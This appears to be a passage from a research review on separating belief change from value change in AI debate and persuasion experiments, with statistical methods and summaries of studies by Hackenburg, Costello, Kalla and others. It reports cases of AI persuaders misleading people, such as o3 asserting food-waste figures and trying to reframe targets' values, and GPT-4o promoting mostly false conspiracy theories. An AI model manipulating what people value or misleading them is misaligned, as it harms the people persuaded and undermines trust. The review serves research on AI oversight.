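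The program also ignored any claim that was not about the nine effects. In a game about school meals, o3 told a target that one proposal's extra menu options would lead to 15 to 20 percent food waste. A person who believed this might change their choice without changing their values. The coding rules described earlier would also treat o3's argument that tight safety controls often hide problems as factual, because it is a claim about what safety controls do. Moore and colleagues give this argument as an example of o3 apparently trying to reframe a target's values.

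It is also unclear how well the payments controlled people's values. Of the 366 completed games with assigned values, Moore and colleagues excluded 182 because the target's first choice, made before the persuader said anything, did not fit those values. A target choosing at random would pick the right proposal a third of the time, so if the excluded targets were choosing at random, about 91 of the 184 remaining games would also have involved random choices. Having targets make several practice choices before the game would be a better check.

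### Getting judges to agree on the facts

An experimenter can test whether a method detects changes in values by stipulating all the relevant facts, such as the 20 assaults prevented and 200 wrongful stops in the earlier trade-off question. Judges take a short quiz to show that they accept these facts, and the debaters argue only about which outcome matters more. If judges change sides, the method should attribute the change to values.

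This test is harder to set up than one with assigned values. As with any stipulated facts, judges may assume unstated details, and a quiz can't check for them all. The debate may also fail to change anyone's values, in which case there would be no change for the method to detect.

Payments can create a value change of a known size. Halfway through, the experimenter raises the amount the judge loses for each assault from $1 to $2 and keeps everything else the same. A judge who understands this should now accept 20 wrongful stops to prevent an assault instead of 10. If the method's estimate rises only to 15, it misses half of the change. The test shows whether the questions can measure a new set of weights, but people may answer differently when a speech has changed what they really care about.

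### Simulated judges

The simplest simulated judge is the formula for support with some random error added. An experimenter can create thousands of these judges, change only their probabilities, and count how often the method wrongly finds a change in values. The experimenter can also add realistic faults, such as making the judges report probabilities that are too close to 50 percent, and measure how large a false change in values each fault produces.

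Simulating judges who follow the formula does not show whether people follow it. The experimenter should therefore also simulate judges who break it, for example by averaging their reasons instead of adding them, and see how badly the method fails.

A language model can play a judge who takes part in a real conversation, but the experimenter then doesn't know the judge's probabilities. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, dealt with this by storing the probabilities outside the language model, in a network of related beliefs. For example, the belief that short videos reduce attention spans supports the claim that social media make people stupid. After each message from a persuader, the simulated person responds in three steps:

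1. A language model splits the message into separate arguments. It rates which beliefs each one concerns, how strongly it supports the persuader's side, and how much it relies on logic, emotion or authority.
2. The program raises or lowers the probabilities in the network. Some simulated people respond to logic, some to emotion and some to authority.
3. A language model writes a reply that fits the new probabilities.

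Moore, Goodman and colleagues compared this model with real people and with an ordinary language model playing the same role. GPT-5.4 rated how human each conversation seemed, from 0 to 100. The new model scored 81.3, real people 80.0 and the ordinary language model 64.7. A language model's rating of how human a conversation seems is weaker evidence than correct predictions of what people come to believe.

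On that harder test, the new model had no clear advantage. The researchers started each simulation with beliefs similar to those of a real person and compared the results. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.143 for the new model and 0.145 for the ordinary one. Predicting one person from others who had started with similar beliefs gave an error of 0.151. The comparison used 76 people and one topic, and Moore, Goodman and colleagues treat it as a pilot.

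The new model was better at resisting empty arguments. When a persuader only repeated that the claim was true or false, the ordinary language model changed its belief by 7.6 percentage points more than when GPT-5 argued properly, while the new model changed its belief by 6.9 points less. As a result, that persuader ranked second out of six against the ordinary model and last against the new one.

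Researchers can't yet use the new model to test whether a method separates beliefs from values, because its network has probabilities but no utilities. It treats even "Felons should regain the right to vote" as a belief. If an emotional appeal would make a real person care more about prisoners, the model can represent this only as a change in probability. Researchers would need to add utilities to the network and let some messages change only those.

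There is also strong evidence against using ordinary language models as stand-ins for human judges. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people explain an opinion and mark any reply that changes it. In each pair, one reply had changed the poster's view and the other had not. Eight language models played the poster and judged each reply separately.

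The models were wrong 41 to 46 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.079 to 0.178, and GPT-5.5 had the highest value (1 − 0.411/0.5 = 0.178). Agreement was about equally poor for claims about facts, values and policies.

Changing the instructions also changed which mistake Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite made more often. When it played the poster, it wrongly accepted a failed argument in 37.6 percent of all cases and wrongly rejected a successful one in 8.0 percent. When it predicted the poster's reaction as an outside observer, the figures were 8.6 and 38.2 percent.

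Some disagreement is expected because Chen and colleagues gave the models no information about the posters' values or backgrounds, and another person might also have reacted differently from the poster. But the results mean that a method's success with simulated judges is weak evidence of how well it works with people. Failure is more informative, because a method that gives wrong answers even when judges follow its own formula is unlikely to do better with people.

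### When one measure is noisier than the other

A method can pass separate tests for beliefs and values and still give the wrong answer when both change. The usual reason is that the belief and value measures differ in *reliability*. Hayes, Allison and Alexander define reliability in *Errors-in-Variables Regression as a Viable Approach to Mediation Analysis* as the proportion of a measure's variation that comes from real differences rather than random error.

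Suppose a debate raises support by 20 points, 10 through beliefs and 10 through values. Beliefs and values are uncorrelated among judges in the same group. Within each group, the belief measure has a reliability of 0.8 and the value measure has a reliability of 0.5, which is plausible given the figures for value questionnaires mentioned earlier.

The experimenter still measures the average changes in beliefs and values correctly. But random error shrinks the coefficients, as in the earlier framing example. Here the coefficient for beliefs shrinks to 0.8 of its true size and the one for values to 0.5. Mediation analysis therefore gives 10 × 0.8 = 8 points through beliefs and 10 × 0.5 = 5 points through values. The other 7 points appear as a direct effect.

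As shares of the total, these are 0.40 through beliefs, 0.25 through values and 0.35 unexplained. An experimenter who ignored the unexplained part would attribute 8 of the remaining 13 points, or 62 percent, to beliefs, when the true share is half. Ignoring it overstates the share of the better-measured route, so a debater who relied equally on information and value appeals would look more informative than they were.

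In the separate tests, this bias would appear as an unexplained part of the effect, not as an effect attributed to the wrong cause. The analysis would attribute 80 percent of the effect to beliefs if only beliefs changed, and 50 percent to values if only values changed, leaving the rest unexplained. But the experimenter could use these percentages to correct the results for a real debate by dividing each estimate by the matching percentage, since 8/0.8 and 5/0.5 both equal 10.

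Dividing in this way works only if beliefs and values are uncorrelated. Suppose their correlation is 0.5 within each group, and that both vary equally and affect support equally. The analysis then gives 10 points through beliefs, 5 through values and 5 unexplained. The figure for beliefs is right only because two errors happen to cancel. Noise in the measure of beliefs lowers it, and it rises by the same amount because the experimenter has measured values badly, so the analysis attributes some of their effect to beliefs. Dividing the figure by 0.8 would wrongly raise it to 12.5.

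Errors-in-variables regression, which Hayes and colleagues recommend, restores the correct coefficients of 10 and 10 as long as the reliabilities are accurate. It subtracts the variation due to random error from each measure before estimating both coefficients together. Few researchers make this kind of correction. Of the 84 articles with mediation analyses that Hayes and colleagues found in *Psychological Science* from 2020 to 2025, only two accounted for measurement error.

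Reducing the error is better still. Cole and Preacher (2014) recommend more reliable measures, several measures of the same thing and simpler models. If one trade-off question has a reliability of 0.5, the average of four similar questions has a reliability of 0.8, as long as their errors are independent. The analysis of uncorrelated beliefs and values would then attribute 8 points to each and leave 4 unexplained.

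### How many judges are needed

Noise also makes small changes in values hard to detect. Suppose the experimenter compares judges who heard a debate with an equal number who did not. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs about

n = 15.7 / (d² × reliability)

Here d is the true change in standard deviations, and 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the chance of detection.

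| True change in values | Judges per group, reliability 0.5 | Judges per group, reliability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 standard deviations | 126 | 79 |
| 0.2 standard deviations | 785 | 491 |
| 0.1 standard deviations | 3,140 | 1,963 |

A debate is likely to produce a much smaller change than the half a standard deviation that Arieli and colleagues achieved by deliberately encouraging kindness. The effect on donations before the tournament debates was about 0.05 standard deviations, and detecting an effect that small would take about 6,300 people per group if each person answered once.

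Measuring values before the debate as well as after it can greatly reduce the number of judges needed. If judges' values are otherwise stable, their answers on a measure with a reliability of 0.8 will correlate at 0.8 between the two occasions. Adjusting for the earlier answers then reduces the number needed by 0.8², or 64 percent, from 491 to 177 per group. With a reliability of 0.5, the reduction is only 25 percent, from 785 to 589.

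Showing that values did *not* change takes even more judges. Suppose the experimenter wants to rule out a change of 0.2 standard deviations in either direction, using a single measurement with a reliability of 0.5. With 785 judges per group, the 95 percent confidence interval would exclude changes of that size in both directions only about 60 percent of the time, even if the debate had no effect on values. Raising this to 80 percent would take about 1,050 judges per group.

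### When to report "cannot tell"

A result that is not statistically significant may mean that a debate left values alone or that the experiment was too small to show a change. A reporting rule can keep these apart. Before the experiment, the researcher chooses the smallest contribution that would matter, such as 3 points of support. After correcting for measurement error, they calculate a 95 percent confidence interval for the part of the effect that passed through beliefs, the part that passed through values and the unexplained part. They then report on each part separately:

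- It **contributed** if the whole interval is above 3 points.
- It **contributed little** if the whole interval is between −3 and 3 points.
- It **reduced support** if the whole interval is below −3 points.
- In all other cases, the researcher **cannot tell**.

The researcher should say that a debater won support only through beliefs if beliefs contributed and both other parts contributed little.

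| Through beliefs | Through values | Unexplained | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 14 | −2 to 2 | −2 to 2 | Only beliefs contributed |
| 8 to 14 | −4 to 8 | −2 to 2 | Beliefs contributed, but cannot tell whether values did |
| 8 to 14 | −2 to 2 | 4 to 10 | Beliefs and something unmeasured contributed |
| 1 to 15 | −2 to 12 | −5 to 7 | Cannot tell |

The confidence intervals cover only random error, so even a narrow interval can miss the true value if, for example, an unmeasured trait affects both beliefs and support. Along with the attribution, the researcher should publish the method's error rates from tests where the cause was known. The researcher should also report how often the method returned "cannot tell" in those tests, because a method that always returned "cannot tell" would have an error rate of zero.

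## What experiments on AI persuasion and debate can show

Most of the main recent experiments on AI persuasion were designed to answer other questions, such as whether AI systems persuade better than people do, rather than to separate changed beliefs from changed values. Most researchers measured a policy attitude, a few measured a factual belief, and one group measured moral judgements. What they measured largely determines what each experiment can show about why people changed their minds.

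### More information persuades more

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after the conversation. The researchers randomly gave the model one of eight instructions, including only to be as persuasive as possible, to concentrate on facts and evidence, or to use moral reframing, presenting a position in terms of values the listener already holds.

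The basic instruction moved agreement by 8.34 points out of 100 compared with a control group, and the instruction to use facts moved it by 10.60. Moral reframing did significantly worse than the basic instruction. The researchers also counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Across the instructions, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion.

The model's instructions were assigned at random, so the emphasis on facts must have caused the larger change. Moral reframing fits an argument to people's existing values, so its poor result does not show that values are hard to change. A fairer test would be to tell the model to change what its listeners care about.

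A year later, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled people in four experiments, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a persuader, without being told whether it was a person or an AI. The AI systems were instructed to supply information. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

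| Persuader | Rise in agreement compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI systems | About 13 points |

The AI systems wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the elite debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. To test whether this explained why the AI was more persuasive, the researchers made some AI systems write at the debaters' speed and length. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and the persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points. These systems were no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation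 in persuasiveness.

### Why a count of claims does not measure beliefs

These results are evidence that people changed their attitudes because they changed their beliefs. A checkable claim gives the listener something new to believe. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, so length alone does not seem to explain the effect. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI, participants' ratings of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points, while their ratings of how well the persuader understood them fell by about 7. The opposite pattern would be more likely if the AI had persuaded mainly through rapport.

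But the main outcome was an attitude, which leaves open whether the claims changed beliefs or values. Suppose each additional claim adds 0.3 points to the facial recognition judge's support. The claim could raise the judge's probability that crime will fall by 0.006, since 0.006 × 50 = 0.3. A stream of facts about stabbings could also make the judge care more about crime, with each claim raising that weight of 50 by 0.75, since 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3. Thirty more claims would add 9 points in either case, so the researcher couldn't tell the two apart from the number of claims and the change in attitude.

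Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot show why more claims persuade more. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. People may also treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. They would then have changed their belief about the quality of the case, but might not remember or accept any single claim. Slowing the AI also reduced everything else it wrote, including any appeals to values.

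The follow-up survey also could not separate changed beliefs from changed values. Five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. People may have forgotten the facts, or a temporary change in their priorities may have worn off. To tell these apart, the researchers would have had to ask about facts and priorities as well as attitudes.

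### Persuaders without facts

If AI persuades mainly through facts, an AI that cannot use them should persuade much less. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025, *Nature*) includes a test of this. The study randomly assigned people to talk with an AI that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election or the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The main outcome was how strongly people preferred one candidate to the other.

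More than 2,000 people took part in the American experiment. About six minutes with the AI supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, according to *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, from the think tank AEI. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs?* reports shifts of about ten points in Canada and Poland. Petrova (2025) reports in *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts* that the AI's effect fell by more than half when the researchers kept it from using facts and evidence.

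This is a stronger test than counting claims, and a stricter one than the values-tailored conversations in *Dialogues on Democracy*, whose instructions did not forbid facts. It shows that factual content mattered a great deal, but not that it mattered more than appeals to values.

In the four-arm facial recognition example, the full debate has an effect of 22 points. Removing the facts cuts the effect to 8, and removing the value appeals cuts it to 10. A researcher who removed only the facts might wrongly conclude that value appeals hardly mattered.

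The experiments lack a condition in which the AI may use facts but may not appeal to values. Even that condition would show only the effects of what the AI says, not whether it changed beliefs or values, because an AI can change beliefs without giving evidence, for example by simply asserting that a candidate is honest.

### Donations and petitions

A change in behaviour may look like better evidence of changed values, since people who give money seem to care. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence, and an AI by 21.3 pence.

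The researchers instructed the AI to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve. Someone who already cared about children would have a good reason to give more after learning that a small gift does more than they had thought. A change in beliefs alone could therefore explain the higher donations. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered participants another £1 and found no remaining effect.

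However, information may matter less for actions than for attitudes. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that AI conversations raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points. The versions of the AI that taught people the most also changed their attitudes the most, but did not get the most signatures. A version's effect on attitudes was uncorrelated with its effect on signing.

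Something other than learning must therefore help explain the signatures. It could be a change in values, but social pressure or a well-timed request could also get someone to sign. The results on attitudes are probably more relevant to research on AI debate, because a judge states a view and does not have to act on it.

### One open conversation and eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Kalla (2026) studied persuasion over eight weeks in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. Some of the 3,160 participants used a chatbot that argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up, without saying that it was trying to persuade them. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation.

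The hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects equal 1 and 21 percentage points. The hidden persuasion may have had a smaller effect partly because people heard less argument, since the persuader had to wait for the subject to come up.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger AI persuasion poses to democracies, because a chatbot cannot make its users sit through an argument. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, similarly argues that the large effects found in studies have not appeared outside them. Kalla's objection is weaker for AI debate, where the judge has agreed to listen and knows that both debaters are trying to win.

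Both of Kalla's effects are changes in attitudes, so neither shows whether beliefs or values changed. A researcher would have a better chance of finding out with the larger effect. By the formula in the previous section, and assuming a perfectly reliable measure, detecting a change of 0.36 standard deviations takes about 120 people per group, while detecting a change of 0.034 takes about 13,600. Determining how much of the smaller change came from beliefs and how much from values would take even more people.

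### Comparing AI conversations with public deliberation

Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, tried to judge whether an AI's influence is legitimate without asking which beliefs or values it changed. Their standard is the deliberative poll, in which organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing material, let them discuss the issue in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. They reason that an AI's influence is more likely to be benign if talking to it moves opinion in the same direction as deliberation does.

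The experiment used 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls, on subjects such as taxes, energy and the design of chatbots. Each of 4,088 Americans talked with one of six language models. Three-quarters discussed the proposals, and the rest talked about travel. The models were discussion partners with no instructions to persuade.

About 44 percent of those who discussed the proposals said the conversation had changed their views. Proposals that had gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after the AI conversations. This association was statistically significant for the political proposals (p = 0.02) and the chatbot proposals (p = 0.01). It did not appear among people who had talked about travel.

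Hewitt and colleagues warn that similar shifts in opinion can have different causes. A deliberative poll could increase support for facial recognition by teaching people how few mistakes it makes, while a chatbot could increase support by a similar amount by making them care more about crime.

Deliberation may also change values, since people hear how a policy would affect others whose lives differ from their own. So even if an AI worked in the same way as a deliberative poll, it might have changed people's values as well as informed them.

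Another result suggests that the two processes did differ. In the deliberative polls, participants' views moved closer together, and the gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed. After the AI conversations, views were slightly more spread out than before, although this change did not differ significantly from the control group's.

### Changed beliefs and accurate beliefs

Researchers can attribute a change to factual beliefs much more directly when they make a factual belief the main outcome. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) did this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that it was true. An AI then argued for or against the theory, and the participant rated their confidence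 again.

The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Its arguments for a theory raised belief by 13.6 points and its arguments against one lowered belief by 12.1 points, a difference that was not statistically significant. The ordinary version gave similar results. The researchers checked the theories against information online and classified 91 percent of them as false.

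The AI changed beliefs in both cases, but it usually informed people in only one of them. A simple way to score this is the squared gap between a person's probability and the truth, where a lower score is better. Consider someone who gives a false theory a probability of 0.55 and then moves by the average amount:

| | Probability of the false theory | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | 0.55 | 0.30 |
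| After the AI argues against it | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| After the AI argues for it | 0.69 | 0.47 |

If two debaters changed only a judge's beliefs, one by informing the judge and the other by misleading them, a method that perfectly separated beliefs from values would give the same result for both. To tell whether a debater informed the judge, researchers also need to compare the judge's new beliefs with the facts.

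Checking whether a debater's statements are true is not enough, because a debater can mislead a judge using only true ones. In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told the AI to use only accurate arguments. The share of clearly false claims in its arguments for conspiracy theories fell to 5.9 percent, from 22.8 percent in the second experiment. The AI became much less persuasive, but it still raised belief by about 4.6 points. The remaining false claims may have caused this increase, or the AI may have chosen true facts that gave a misleading picture.

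People's sense of having learned something is a poor guide to whether the information was true. Participants in the first two experiments said that the AI gave them more new information when it argued for a conspiracy theory than when it argued against one. In the comparison with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found that participants were hardly more likely to suspect a persuader of making things up when more of its claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). The total number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, so the "information" that persuades people includes false claims.

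The studies of voters have the same problem. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), the political communication researchers Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that AI persuaders can spread more inaccuracies for one side than the other, even when told to be truthful.

One result from the first experiment is more encouraging for debate. After the AI had argued for a theory, participants learned that it had misled them, and a second AI conversation corrected its false claims. Their belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. An opponent in a debate could make similar corrections, although the judge would not have the researchers' word that the first debater had lied. This kind of correction isn't available when a persuader has changed what someone cares about.

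### Changed moral judgements

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, came closest to using values as the outcome measure. They asked 53 people, most of them young adults in Hong Kong, to rate how immoral certain actions were on a 9-point scale. In one scenario, a manager promotes a relative who has performed badly. For four scenarios, each participant talked with a chatbot that tried to change their rating, and for four others, with a chatbot that talked about something non-moral.

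If a rating was above 5, the chatbot argued for leniency, and if it was below 5, the chatbot argued for a stricter view. The average ratings were:

| Chatbot's aim | Before | After | About two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| More lenient view (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| No moral discussion (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The changes in ratings were statistically significant with the persuasive chatbot but not with the neutral one. However, the persuasive chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and unusually high or low answers tend to move that way anyway when people answer again. The neutral conversations included both high and low ratings, so these movements could cancel out in the average. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation for the difference. Choosing the direction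 of persuasion at random for every scenario would have been a simpler safeguard.

It is also unclear whether the participants' values changed. A chatbot could make someone more lenient towards the manager by suggesting that nobody else wanted the job, or that the relative's poor results had an innocent cause. The participant would then be applying the same values to different facts. The researchers do not report asking what participants assumed about the scenarios. Participants may also have used the scale differently after hearing about worse behaviour.

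When the chatbot argued for leniency, people judged the actions less immoral but did not want significantly less severe punishment. When it argued for strictness, people wanted more severe punishment, but only at the later survey. The experiment shows that a chatbot can change moral judgements about particular cases for at least two weeks. To show that the chatbot changed values, the researchers would need to hold the facts of each case constant and test whether the change extended to new cases involving the same principle.

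### Debates about contested facts

In all these experiments, people heard from one persuader at a time. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) compared this arrangement with a debate. Sixty-eight people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half sceptical, judged whether claims about the disease were true or false, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical masks.

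In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the judge could question them. In the others, a single copy argued for an answer that was right half the time, a format called consultancy. The researchers analysed 448 sessions of each kind:

| Judges | Correct before debate | Correct after debate | Correct before consultancy | Correct after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
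| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 percentage points for both mainstream and sceptical judges. Its advantage over consultancy was large for mainstream judges but not statistically significant for sceptical ones. A single persuader can also make beliefs less accurate. When judges in the consultancy sessions started with the right answer and the AI argued for the wrong one, only 49 percent kept the right answer.

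In this experiment, it is fairly easy to tell whether debate changed the judges' factual beliefs or their values, because the verdict is itself a factual belief. Unless judges were only expressing loyalty to a side, a changed verdict means a changed belief, which the researchers could check against the scientific evidence. The experiment is therefore good evidence that debate can inform judges about disputed facts.

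Judges in the experiment gave a true-or-false answer and their confidence in it before and after each session, and explained their final answer in writing. None of this measures their values, so the experiment does not show what would happen in a debate about policy. A judge who learns that cloth masks work less well still has to decide how much inconvenience a given reduction in infections is worth. The same judges could also have answered questions about this trade-off and about mask rules before and after each debate.

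### Debates about subjective questions

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, studied questions that facts alone cannot settle, using 145 scenarios and questions, most of them moral dilemmas. Four language models argued against one another, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the winner. Before the debates, the researchers recorded which answer each debater gave when it was not asked to persuade anyone.

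Before choosing a side, each debater read a description of an imaginary judge, which the researchers had written to conflict with the debater's own answer. One described a vindictive person who favoured vigilante justice. The debaters tended to choose the side that the imaginary judge would like, but they won more often when they argued for their original answer.

Only the debaters saw the descriptions of the judge. The real judge had instructions to be objective and did not play the person described, so the experiment did not test whether debaters could persuade judges with different values. It shows how debaters respond to what they think a judge values, but not whether they can change those values.

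The main outcome was the share of debates each model won. A model might win a debate about a moral dilemma by pointing out a likely consequence, by making a principle seem more important, or for some other reason. When the debaters took turns, for instance, the one who spoke second had a significant advantage. The published procedure does not measure the judge's values before and after the debate.

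Neither of these debate experiments therefore shows how often debaters win by changing what judges care about. The debating-tournament study and the comparison of assigned and real values, both described earlier, don't show this either.

### The attribution each experiment supports

| Experiment | Main outcome | Main result | Attribution it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Policy attitude | Instruction to use facts: 10.60 points; basic instruction: 8.34 | Factual content increases persuasion; the route is unmeasured |
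| Lin and colleagues | Candidate preference | Effect fell by more than half without facts | Factual content matters; the role of values is unknown |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Policy attitude, donations | AI: about 13 points; elite debaters: 8.3 | Fits a change in beliefs but does not measure one |
| Kalla | Policy attitude | One open conversation: 0.36 standard deviations; eight weeks of hidden persuasion: 0.034 | None |
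| Hewitt and colleagues | Policy attitude | Shifts resembled those in deliberative polls | None |
| Costello and colleagues | Factual belief | Belief in conspiracy theories rose by 13.6 points or fell by 12.1 | Beliefs changed, and often became less accurate |
| Teng and colleagues | Moral judgement | Ratings moved by 0.5 to 1.25 points on a 9-point scale | Judgements of cases changed, possibly through values |
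| Rahman and colleagues | Factual verdict | Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debate | Beliefs changed and became more accurate on average |
| Carro and colleagues | Verdict on a subjective question | Debaters won more often when defending their original answer | None |
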